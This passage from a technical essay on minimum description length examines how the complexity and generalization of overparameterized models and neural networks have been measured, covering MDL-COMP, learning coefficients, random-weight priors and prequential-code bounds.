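In *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models*, Dwivedi, Singh and colleagues (2020) look for a principled choice of code in a simpler setting, linear regression with *n* examples and *d* parameters. When *d* is larger than *n*, the model can usually fit any responses exactly. Since the responses can be any real numbers, the denominator of the NML code is then infinite. Limiting the responses to some range makes the denominator finite, but the complexity then collapses as it does for networks, depending only on the size of the range and not on the inputs or *d*.

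They also object that a complexity measure based on one luckiness function would depend on which function the user chose. So they take a family of luckiness functions, find the one whose code has the fewest expected extra bits compared with a code based on the true distribution, and add the bits needed to tell Bob which function it is. Each function in the family corresponds to a form of ridge regression, which penalizes the squares of the parameters.

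A family with a single penalty strength for all directions would be too small to show how far the data can be compressed. If the family instead allowed arbitrary penalty matrices, describing the chosen matrix would take on the order of *d*² or *n*² bits, whichever is smaller, which would far exceed the bits for the data. Dwivedi and colleagues allow a separate penalty strength for each principal direction of the inputs (one of the directions along which the inputs vary independently). Bob can work out the directions from the inputs, which he already has, so Alice sends only the strengths.

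For direction *i*, let ρᵢ measure how much the inputs vary along it, let *w*ᵢ be the true parameter in that direction, and let σ² be the variance of the noise. Summed over the directions, the expected extra bits, or redundancy, come to

$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{\min(n,d)}\log_2\left(1+\frac{\rho_i w_i^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

A direction in which ρᵢ*w*ᵢ² is three times the noise variance contributes one bit, and a direction with no signal contributes nothing. The sum has at most *n* terms, however many parameters the model has. Dwivedi and colleagues prove that the redundancy bounds the average squared error of the best ridge estimator on the noise-free responses at the training inputs, though not at new ones.

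The full measure, MDL-COMP, divides by *n* and includes bits for the penalty strengths. In simulations with 200 examples and independent Gaussian inputs, it grew in proportion to *d* up to about 200 parameters and only as log *d* beyond that. When some input directions had much more variance than others, the growth was not always linear even below 200. The bound for the neural tangent kernel, a kernel method that approximates very wide networks, depends on the number of layers only through the signal-to-noise ratio, so adding layers to such models need not increase their complexity.

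This improves on counting parameters, but MDL-COMP still depends on a code for the penalty strengths. Dwivedi and colleagues use ½ log₂ λᵢ bits to encode a strength λᵢ, which changes the terms of the sum to ½ log₂(ρᵢ + σ²/*w*ᵢ²). Take a direction with ρᵢ = 100 and σ² = 1. If *w*ᵢ² is 1, it contributes 3.3 bits to both the redundancy and the full sum. If *w*ᵢ² is 0.0001, it contributes less than 0.01 bits to the redundancy but 6.7 to the full sum, because the best λᵢ is now very large and takes more bits to encode. So whether a weak signal makes the problem simpler or more complex depends on how Alice encodes the penalty. The formula also leaves out the bits for the precision of the strengths. When there are fewer parameters than examples, these would add the classical ½ log₂ *n* bits per parameter.

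MDL-COMP uses codes built from ridge regression, chosen partly because it is known to predict well, so that choice rests on experience with prediction rather than on the worst-case principle. Calculating MDL-COMP also requires the true parameters. The practical version replaces these with estimates and uses a single penalty strength. On 19 public datasets, choosing the strength this way tended to beat cross-validation when there were few examples per parameter, and the advantage faded as examples were added. On brain scans of people watching films, the estimated redundancy correlated with the test error across 50 brain locations, with a coefficient of 0.69.

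### How much the prior matters as data accumulate

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks, keeps the prior and asks how much of the codelength depends on it. Under certain conditions, the Bayesian codelength of *n* labels is

$$-\log_2 p(y_{1:n}) = nL_n(w^*) + \lambda\log_2 n - (m-1)\log_2\log n + \text{a bounded term}.$$

*L*ₙ(*w*\*) is the average loss of the best weights in bits per label, λ is the learning coefficient, and *m* is a whole number in a small correction term. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* proves a matching result for a two-part code that gives a distribution a short codeword if a large volume of weights produces nearly the same predictions.

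The learning coefficient λ describes how this volume shrinks as Alice demands more accuracy. For a small tolerance ε, the volume of weights whose expected loss is within ε of the best is roughly proportional to ε^λ, so halving the tolerance takes about λ more bits. In a model with two weights, λ is 1 if the loss is an ordinary bowl around the best point, and ½ if one weight doesn't affect the loss, which turns the bowl into a valley. More complicated shapes can make λ even smaller. A regular model with *d* weights has λ = *d*/2, which gives the familiar (*d*/2) log₂ *n*, and models with redundant weights have a smaller λ.

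Changing the prior does not change λ, provided that both priors lie between two positive limits near the best weights. Replacing one with the other then multiplies the volume by a factor that stays between fixed limits as ε shrinks, so the exponent stays the same and the logarithm of the factor goes into the bounded term. For a Bayesian learner, λ also determines the error on new data. The expected codelength of one more label is the difference between two successive codelengths. A constant cancels in that difference, leaving an excess loss of about λ/*n* nats, or 0.006 per label with λ = 300 and 50,000 labels. Of the quantities in this section, λ is the best candidate for a measure of a network's complexity that doesn't depend on the choice of prior.

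The bounded term stops growing with *n*, but it can still be large. With 50,000 labels, each weight contributes only ½ log₂ 50,000 = 7.8 bits to the λ term, even in a regular model. Widening the prior's standard deviation from 0.1 to 32, as Lotfi and colleagues did, can add as much as 8.3 bits per weight, so the prior can matter as much as the λ term, which is supposed to dominate.

Redundant weights shrink the λ term but not necessarily the bounded term. Bushnaq's description length, which works for any amount of data, shows how large the bounded term can be. Suppose each of a million weights can vary over half the width of the prior's box without changing the predictions much. Suitable combinations of weights then fill one part in 2^1,000,000 of the box, so the description length is a million bits. If λ is 300 and there are 50,000 labels, the λ term accounts for only about 4,700 of those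 bits, and nearly all the rest depend on the box.

A Bayesian code that starts by giving every class equal probability wouldn't use a million extra bits on CIFAR-10, because encoding all the labels at equal probabilities takes only 166,000 bits. In such a case, 50,000 labels would be too few for the expansion to describe the codelength or for λ to be a reliable guide. Bushnaq notes that the main theorems assume unlimited data, but says they hold up pretty well in practice with finite data.

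The bounded term can also change which solution has the shorter code. Suppose one solution has λ = 100, and another has λ = 300 but saves 0.01 bits per label. Without the bounded terms, the first has the shorter code up to about 370,000 labels, and the second does after that. If the prior adds 1,000 bits to the second solution's code, the crossover moves to about 480,000 labels.

### Learning coefficients of language models

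*Compressibility Measures Complexity* tests whether λ tracks how far real networks can be compressed, using Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights at several stages of training. It rounds each model's weights to evenly spaced values and finds the smallest number of values that keeps the increase in loss to at most 0.5. The more values a model needs, the less compressible it is. It estimates λ by sampling weights close to the trained ones and measuring how much higher their average loss is.

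Within each model, the required number of values rose with the estimated λ. Over selected stretches of training, a straight line accounted for at least 98% of the variation. Other tolerances gave similar curves. Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones also mostly gave the expected pattern, except that the largest model's curve flattened late in training. Adding noise proportional to each weight fitted the prediction too, but adding equal noise to all weights gave more complicated results. The curves for removing attention heads were too jagged to use.

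The correlation is weaker evidence than 98% suggests, because the estimated λ and the required number of values both tend to rise during training. Plotting the number of values against the training step gives similar curves, so any other quantity that grows steadily during training might fit about as well.

The sizes don't match either. The paper's formula gives λ log₂(1/ε) bits for all the weights together. With λ = 500 and ε = 0.5, that is 500 bits, whereas even two possible values per weight would take 6.9 billion bits for the largest model. One possible reason is that the estimates of λ are far too low. They are only in the hundreds for models with up to billions of weights, which the paper lists as unrealistic, and they change with the settings of the sampling method. Another is that the formula omits the constant factor in the volume, which goes into the bounded term. Rounding every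 weight to the same grid is also a crude code that may use many more bits than the best one.

The experiments support using λ to compare the compressibility of one model at different stages of training. They didn't measure the generalization gap, so they don't test whether a smaller λ makes a network generalize better.

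## Codes defined by the architecture and the training algorithm

The learning coefficient λ hardly depends on the prior, but it accounts for only part of a codelength, and the rest still requires a prior. One proposal takes that prior from the network itself. Training usually starts from random weights, so whoever builds a network has already chosen a distribution over weights, and the architecture turns it into a distribution over functions. If Alice and Bob base their code on this distribution, they don't have to choose a prior themselves.

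### Functions computed by random weights

Take a fixed list of inputs, and treat two weight settings as the same function if they give the same label to every input on the list. The prior probability of a function *f* is the chance that randomly drawn weights θ compute it, and its codelength follows as usual:

$$P(f) = \Pr\left[\text{random weights } \theta \text{ compute } f\right], \qquad L(f) = -\log_2 P(f).$$

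If one random network in 1,000 computes *f*, then *f* takes about 10 bits.

This code adds up the probabilities of all the weight settings that compute the same function, so it uses no bits to specify the order of the units or the scale of their weights. With ReLUs, the width of the prior hardly matters either. In a ReLU network without bias terms (constants added to a unit's input), multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies every output by a positive number, which leaves the predicted classes unchanged. Doubling the width of a Gaussian prior therefore adds nothing to the description of the function such a network computes, although it added 459 kbits to the description of a million precisely determined weights.

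The same prior also gives a code for labels. If random weights fit all *m* training labels with probability *P*(*S*), Alice can send those labels in −log₂ *P*(*S*) bits. According to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, *P*(*S*) is at most roughly *e*^(−*m*ε), where ε is the error on new data, so a short code for the labels implies a low error. If 50,000 labels took 10,000 bits, the error would be at most about 14%. But Alice would have to draw about 2^10,000 random networks to find one that fits, so nobody can measure a probability this small by sampling. Researchers have therefore studied this prior mostly on much smaller problems.

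In 2019, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis studied Boolean functions, which turn a string of bits into a single bit. They listed a function's outputs for all inputs in a fixed order and measured its complexity by how short the list became under a method based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which exploits repeated patterns. For ReLU networks, the prior probability of a function fell exponentially as its complexity rose. They argued that networks generalize because this preference for simple functions matches structure in real data. However, they could not change the preference much, so some other property of the networks might have been responsible for generalization.

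### Weakening the preference for simple functions

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, the preprint of the paper cited above, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) replaced the ReLUs with tanh units, which squash their input into the range from −1 to 1. When the standard deviation of the initial weights, σ_w, is large, these networks become chaotic and their preference for simple functions weakens.

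Mingard and colleagues' main experiment used functions of seven bits, which have 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They used networks with 10 layers of 40 units and estimated the prior from 100 million random draws of the weights. They then trained networks with σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8 until the networks fitted 64 of the inputs perfectly, and tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points.

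The 64 training labels are consistent with 2⁶⁴ functions, and a learner that picks one of these functions at random does no better than guessing on unseen inputs. The networks with σ_w = 1 made far fewer errors than those with σ_w = 8 on simple target functions, but both did badly on very complex ones.

The networks with σ_w = 8 still preferred simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. In code terms, these functions took about 45 bits instead of the 128 they would take if all functions were equally likely. (A hundred million draws can't reveal a probability this low directly, so the figure is an extrapolation.)

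This wasn't enough because the number of functions grows as fast as 2^*K* with complexity *K*. Suppose that each function has a probability proportional to 2^(−α*K*). The functions of complexity *K* then have a total probability proportional to

$$2^K \times 2^{-\alpha K} = 2^{(1-\alpha)K}.$$

If α = 1, the two effects cancel, and a random network is equally likely to compute a function of any complexity. If α = 0.8, a complexity of 100 is 1,024 times as likely as a complexity of 50. The networks with σ_w = 1 were close to the α = 1 case, and those with σ_w = 8 mostly computed complex functions. In one test with 100 training inputs, 10,000 samples from the networks with σ_w = 1 contained no solution with a complexity above about 70, and 10,000 from those with σ_w = 8 contained none below about 70.

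Mingard and colleagues also trained fully connected tanh networks to 100% training accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Test error increased with σ_w and the number of layers, both of which make these networks more chaotic. When 25% or 50% of the MNIST labels were wrong, the networks with the stronger preference had a smaller advantage, as they had for complex targets in the seven-bit problem.

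Changing σ_w also changes where training starts, so the chaotic networks might do worse because gradient descent works differently on them. Mingard and colleagues have good evidence against this for the seven-bit problem. They multiplied the prior by an estimate of how likely functions of each complexity are to fit the training labels, and the product predicted fairly well which complexities training found. An exact Bayesian calculation for infinitely wide networks also came close to the trained networks' results. For images, the researchers could not calculate how likely functions of each complexity are to fit, so the case for the prior relies on the similarity between the two sets of results.

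### Other architectures prefer other functions

A prior taken from a network depends on the kind of network. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, drew random weights for many architectures, evaluated each network on a regular grid of inputs, and measured the complexity of the resulting pattern in three ways: the average frequency of its component waves, the average order of its component polynomials, and its size under Lempel–Ziv compression. The three measures mostly agreed. The table lists the effect of each design choice.

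| Simpler functions | Little effect | More complex functions |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs and similar activations | Number of units per layer | Tanh, Gaussian and sine activations |
| Small weights | Size of the bias terms | Large weights |
| Layer normalization | | More layers |
| Residual connections | | Multiplying internal signals |

Layer normalization rescales the signals in a layer to a standard mean and spread, and residual connections add a layer's input to its output. The effects of depth and weight size on the complexity of the function a network computes depend on its activation function. ReLU networks computed simple functions at every depth and weight size that Teney and colleagues tried, but with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose steeply as depth and weight size increased.

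The result for the number of units helps the MDL account. Codes for weights usually need more bits for a wider network, so they don't easily explain why very wide networks generalize. If widening a network hardly changes how complex its random functions are, a code based on those functions need not use more bits for the extra units.

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for low frequencies. It adds up sine waves of fixed frequencies, and its weights set the size and position of each wave. With random weights, it produces something like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but it generalizes so badly that they call it practically useless. Other researchers had found that networks with random weights generalized well if they happened to fit the training data. Teney and colleagues reproduced this with ordinary networks but not with the sine-wave network. Since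 no gradient descent was involved, this supports the idea that the prior matters, but it also shows that not every network has a helpful prior.

Drawing weights uniformly doesn't make the prior neutral. Teney and colleagues compare this to describing points in a plane by rectangular or polar coordinates. If we draw a point uniformly by area from a disk of radius 1, it lies within ½ of the center with probability ¼. If we instead draw its distance from the center and its angle uniformly, the probability is ½. The same inner disk therefore takes 2 bits to describe in the first case and 1 bit in the second. An architecture is likewise a choice of coordinates for functions, so taking the code from the network means accepting its designer's choices.

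### Codes that belong to a training procedure

The training algorithm can also define a code. A prequential code encodes each block of labels using the predictions of a network trained on the earlier blocks. Its length depends on the whole learning procedure and the data, and it does not assign a separate codelength to the final weights.

Suppose one procedure starts from random weights and reaches θ after training on all the labels, while another starts at θ and never changes it. The first might have a regret of tens of thousands of bits. The second has zero regret because it uses the final network to predict every label, even if θ memorized random labels. As with any code, Alice and Bob can rule this out only by fixing the procedure, including its starting weights, before they see the labels.

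Yang and colleagues relate the regret to a code for weights that the training algorithm defines. If the training images *X* stay fixed and a network is trained on each of many independent draws of their labels *Y* from the true distribution *P*(*Y* | *X*), the trained weights θ follow a distribution *T*(θ | *X*). The corresponding code gives θ a codelength of −log₂ *T*(θ | *X*), so weights that the algorithm often produces on these images have short codewords.

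If the algorithm has no randomness of its own, the average codelength of the weights is the entropy *H*(θ | *X*), the average of −log₂ *T*(θ | *X*). If it uses random seeds or random batches, Bob can recover the bits that went into those choices by the bits-back argument, and the average falls to

$$D = H(\theta \mid X) - H(\theta \mid X, Y).$$

The theorem states that, under one condition, the expected regret is at least *D* plus a nonnegative term that measures how far the prequential predictions are from the true label distribution.

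### The condition

The theorem requires that

$$p_\theta(Y \mid X) \ge T(Y \mid X, \theta).$$

The left side is the probability that the trained network gives to its training labels. The right side is the probability of those labels for someone who knows the images, the final weights and the algorithm. The proof starts from the regret, which is the logarithm of the ratio of *p*_θ(*Y* | *X*) to the probability that the prequential code gives to the labels. Under the condition, replacing the numerator with *T*(*Y* | *X*, θ) makes the ratio no larger. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the new ratio is the codelength of the weights plus the extra term.

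Yang and colleagues expect the condition to hold when the network fits its labels almost perfectly and many different label sequences lead to the same weights. They say it fails when the network underfits, as with the three small CIFAR-100 networks that had negative regret, or when it memorizes so strongly that the weights practically identify the labels and the right side is close to 1. They can't check the condition directly because nobody has a formula for the distribution of weights that a deep learning algorithm produces.

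The condition can hold for every label sequence that can occur only if its two sides are equal. For given images and weights, both sides are probability distributions over label sequences, so each adds up to 1, and the left side cannot be larger for one sequence without being smaller for another. The network's predicted probabilities would therefore have to match exactly the probabilities of the training labels given the images and weights, and nothing in ordinary training ensures this.

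The problem is worse if training always ends with every label correct. The images and weights then determine the labels, so the right side is 1 and the condition requires a training loss of exactly zero. A classifier with the usual softmax output cannot reach zero loss with finite weights.

A similar conclusion holds without the condition, however. The weights can't contain more information about the labels than the labels themselves have once the images are known, and no code can send the labels in fewer bits on average than that. Writing *L*_preq for the prequential codelength, we get

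$$D \le H(Y \mid X) \le \mathbb{E}[L_{\text{preq}}].$$

When the final training loss is close to zero, the regret almost equals *L*_preq, so the theorem's conclusion is nearly right. But the same argument works for any other label code, including the uniform one, so it doesn't show a special connection between prequential coding and the weights.

The inequality also shows how short the weights' description can be under this code. If the images fully determine the labels and training has no randomness, the weights take 0 bits. If people mislabeled 0.5% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images at random, *D* is at most about 3,100 bits. For uniformly random labels, the limit is about 166,000 bits. The code can therefore describe the weights in far fewer bits for true labels than for random ones, but only because *T*(θ | *X*) already depends on the true relationship between images and labels. Alice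 and Bob couldn't use this code without knowing that relationship, which is what the network is supposed to learn.

### The generalization bound

Yang and colleagues turn their theorem into a bound on test error, using Blum and Langford's 2003 result. In this setting, someone randomly splits *m* + *n* labeled examples into *m* for training and *n* for testing. Suppose a network makes *a* training errors and *b* test errors. The chance that at least *b* of these *a* + *b* errors would land in the test set is

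$$\text{Bucket}(m,n,a,b) = \sum_{t=b}^{a+b} \frac{\binom{n}{t}\binom{m}{a+b-t}}{\binom{m+n}{a+b}}.$$

The bound rules out *b* test errors only if this chance is below a threshold, which is smaller for networks with longer descriptions.

The distribution *T*(θ | *X*) depends on which images are in the training set, so the description has to specify the split as well as the weights. There are C(*m* + *n*, *m*) possible splits, where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *N*. For deterministic training with expected regret *R*, the threshold is

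$$\beta = \frac{\delta}{2\binom{m+n}{m}}\, 2^{-2R/\delta}.$$

To see whether the bound can exclude a test error of 100%, set *b* = *n*. Only the term with *t* = *n* remains, because no more than *n* errors can fall in the test set:

$$\text{Bucket}(m,n,a,n) = \frac{\binom{m}{a}}{\binom{m+n}{a+n}} = \frac{m!\,(a+n)!}{a!\,(m+n)!} = \frac{\binom{a+n}{n}}{\binom{m+n}{m}} \ge \frac{1}{\binom{m+n}{m}} > \beta.$$

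The last step holds because δ/2 is below 1 and the regret isn't negative. So the bound as stated never rules out a network that gets every test example wrong, regardless of the number of training errors.

All the splits are equally likely, so every possible outcome has a probability of at least 1/C(*m* + *n*, *m*), and the threshold is always lower than that. For instance, two training and two test examples can be split in six ways. A network with no training errors and two test errors then has a Bucket value of 1/6, while the threshold with δ = 0.05 is at most 1/240.

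Dropping the factor for the split wouldn't repair the bound at realistic dataset sizes. With 50,000 training examples, 10,000 test examples and no training errors, the Bucket value for 100% test error is about 2^−39,000. The formula multiplies the regret by 2/δ, which is 40 for δ = 0.05, so the bound could rule out 100% test error only if the regret were below about 975 bits. Blier and Ollivier's shortest prequential code for CIFAR-10 was 34,600 bits long.

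The version for training with randomness has the same problem. It bounds a measure of the distance between the training error and the error on all *m* + *n* examples. That distance is at most ln((*m* + *n*)/*m*), even if every test prediction is wrong, but the bound is at least ln C(*m* + *n*, *m*)/*m*, which is never smaller. With 50,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, the distance is at most 0.18 and the bound is at least 0.54.

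These problems don't affect the measured correlations between regret and the generalization gap, but neither bound currently gives a guarantee about test error when regret is low.

### Do networks and real data prefer the same simplicity?

The random-weight prior has better experimental support, but its fit to real data still needs explaining. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems share a lot of structure and that neural networks have biases that match it. They measure this structure by Kolmogorov complexity in a fixed programming language. Almost all possible strings are complex, but according to the paper such strings rarely occur in practice. If the labels people care about have low complexity, a learner biased toward simple labelings can succeed on them. The no-free-lunch theorem then has little bearing on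 real problems, because it averages over all labelings.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, connects this view with the Occam bound. A model can include a huge range of functions and still generalize if it favors some of them regardless of the data. Wilson calls this preference a soft inductive bias. With a prior based on Kolmogorov complexity in a fixed language, the bound is tightest for simple functions.

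Some of the evidence for a shared preference comes from language models with random weights, which Goldblum and colleagues found to favor simple sequences. Teney and colleagues confirmed this with untrained copies of GPT-2. They gave each copy one random token, had it generate 100 more by always choosing the most probable, and averaged the Lempel–Ziv complexity over 1,000 such sequences. The sequences were fairly simple, though a random model could have produced disordered ones. Here too the preference depends on the design, since replacing GPT-2's usual activation with ReLUs made the sequences simpler still, while tanh or sine activations made them more complex.

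Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, objects that every predictor corresponds to some code and therefore favors whatever is simple under that code. Any computable prediction method also counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's universal prior under some choice of universal machine and resource limits. He accepts that the match between the networks' prior and Lempel–Ziv compression is interesting and possibly significant, but he doubts that it is useful, or even meaningful, to treat this prior as a stand-in for a universal preference for simplicity.

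The objection is right about codes chosen after seeing the predictor. It is weaker against the experiments, because nobody designed Lempel–Ziv compression to fit neural networks, and most priors over functions would show no connection with it. Mingard and colleagues also report similar results with other complexity measures. The match is therefore a real finding about these networks.

However, this finding is about particular compressors, not Kolmogorov complexity. Each function in the seven-bit problem is a string of only 128 bits. A change of reference machine that shifts description lengths by a few hundred bits could put these functions in any order, so the invariance theorem gives no reason to think that the functions that the networks are most likely to produce are also the simplest in Python or Lisp.

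Functions with short Python programs are not always easy for neural networks to learn. Teney and colleagues trained networks on lists of whole numbers from 0 to 15, where the label is 1 if the sum of the list leaves a remainder of at most *M*/2 when divided by *M*, for *M* = 10, 7 or 4. In Python, the rule for *M* = 4 is `sum(x)%4<=2`, which has 11 characters. The rule for 7 is equally long, and the rule for 10 is one character longer. Yet ReLU networks solved only the task with *M* = 10. On the other two, they could fit the training data perfectly but did not generalize.

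As *M* gets smaller, the label changes more often as the sum increases. ReLU networks prefer functions that change slowly here, which is different from preferring functions with short programs. Some networks with other activations learned all three tasks once Teney and colleagues had adjusted how strongly the activations responded, and the more rapidly changing tasks needed a stronger response. Many real labels change slowly, as when a digit keeps its label after a slight shift, so this narrower preference might explain a good part of the networks' success without appealing to programming languages.

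The match between networks and data is also partly the result of selection. Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLUs, residual connections and layer normalization became popular because researchers were looking for designs that work on real data. This selection only slightly weakens a guarantee based on the Occam bound, since specifying the chosen design takes few bits. If researchers kept the architectures whose priors suited their datasets, the match is no coincidence, but we still need to explain why one small set of designs works on so many different problems. Mingard and colleagues suspect that the networks' biases reflect something deep about the structure of the natural world, but they don't identify it.

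Sterkenburg thinks that finding a network's preference is only a starting point, and that researchers should then ask which kinds of data that preference suits. Teney and colleagues give an example where the simplest function is the wrong one. They placed a colored band next to images of handwritten digits, so that in training both the color and the digit predicted the target value. Networks that preferred simple functions relied on the color. Accuracy on the digits was highest for networks that preferred functions of intermediate complexity, and fell when the preferred functions became too complex.
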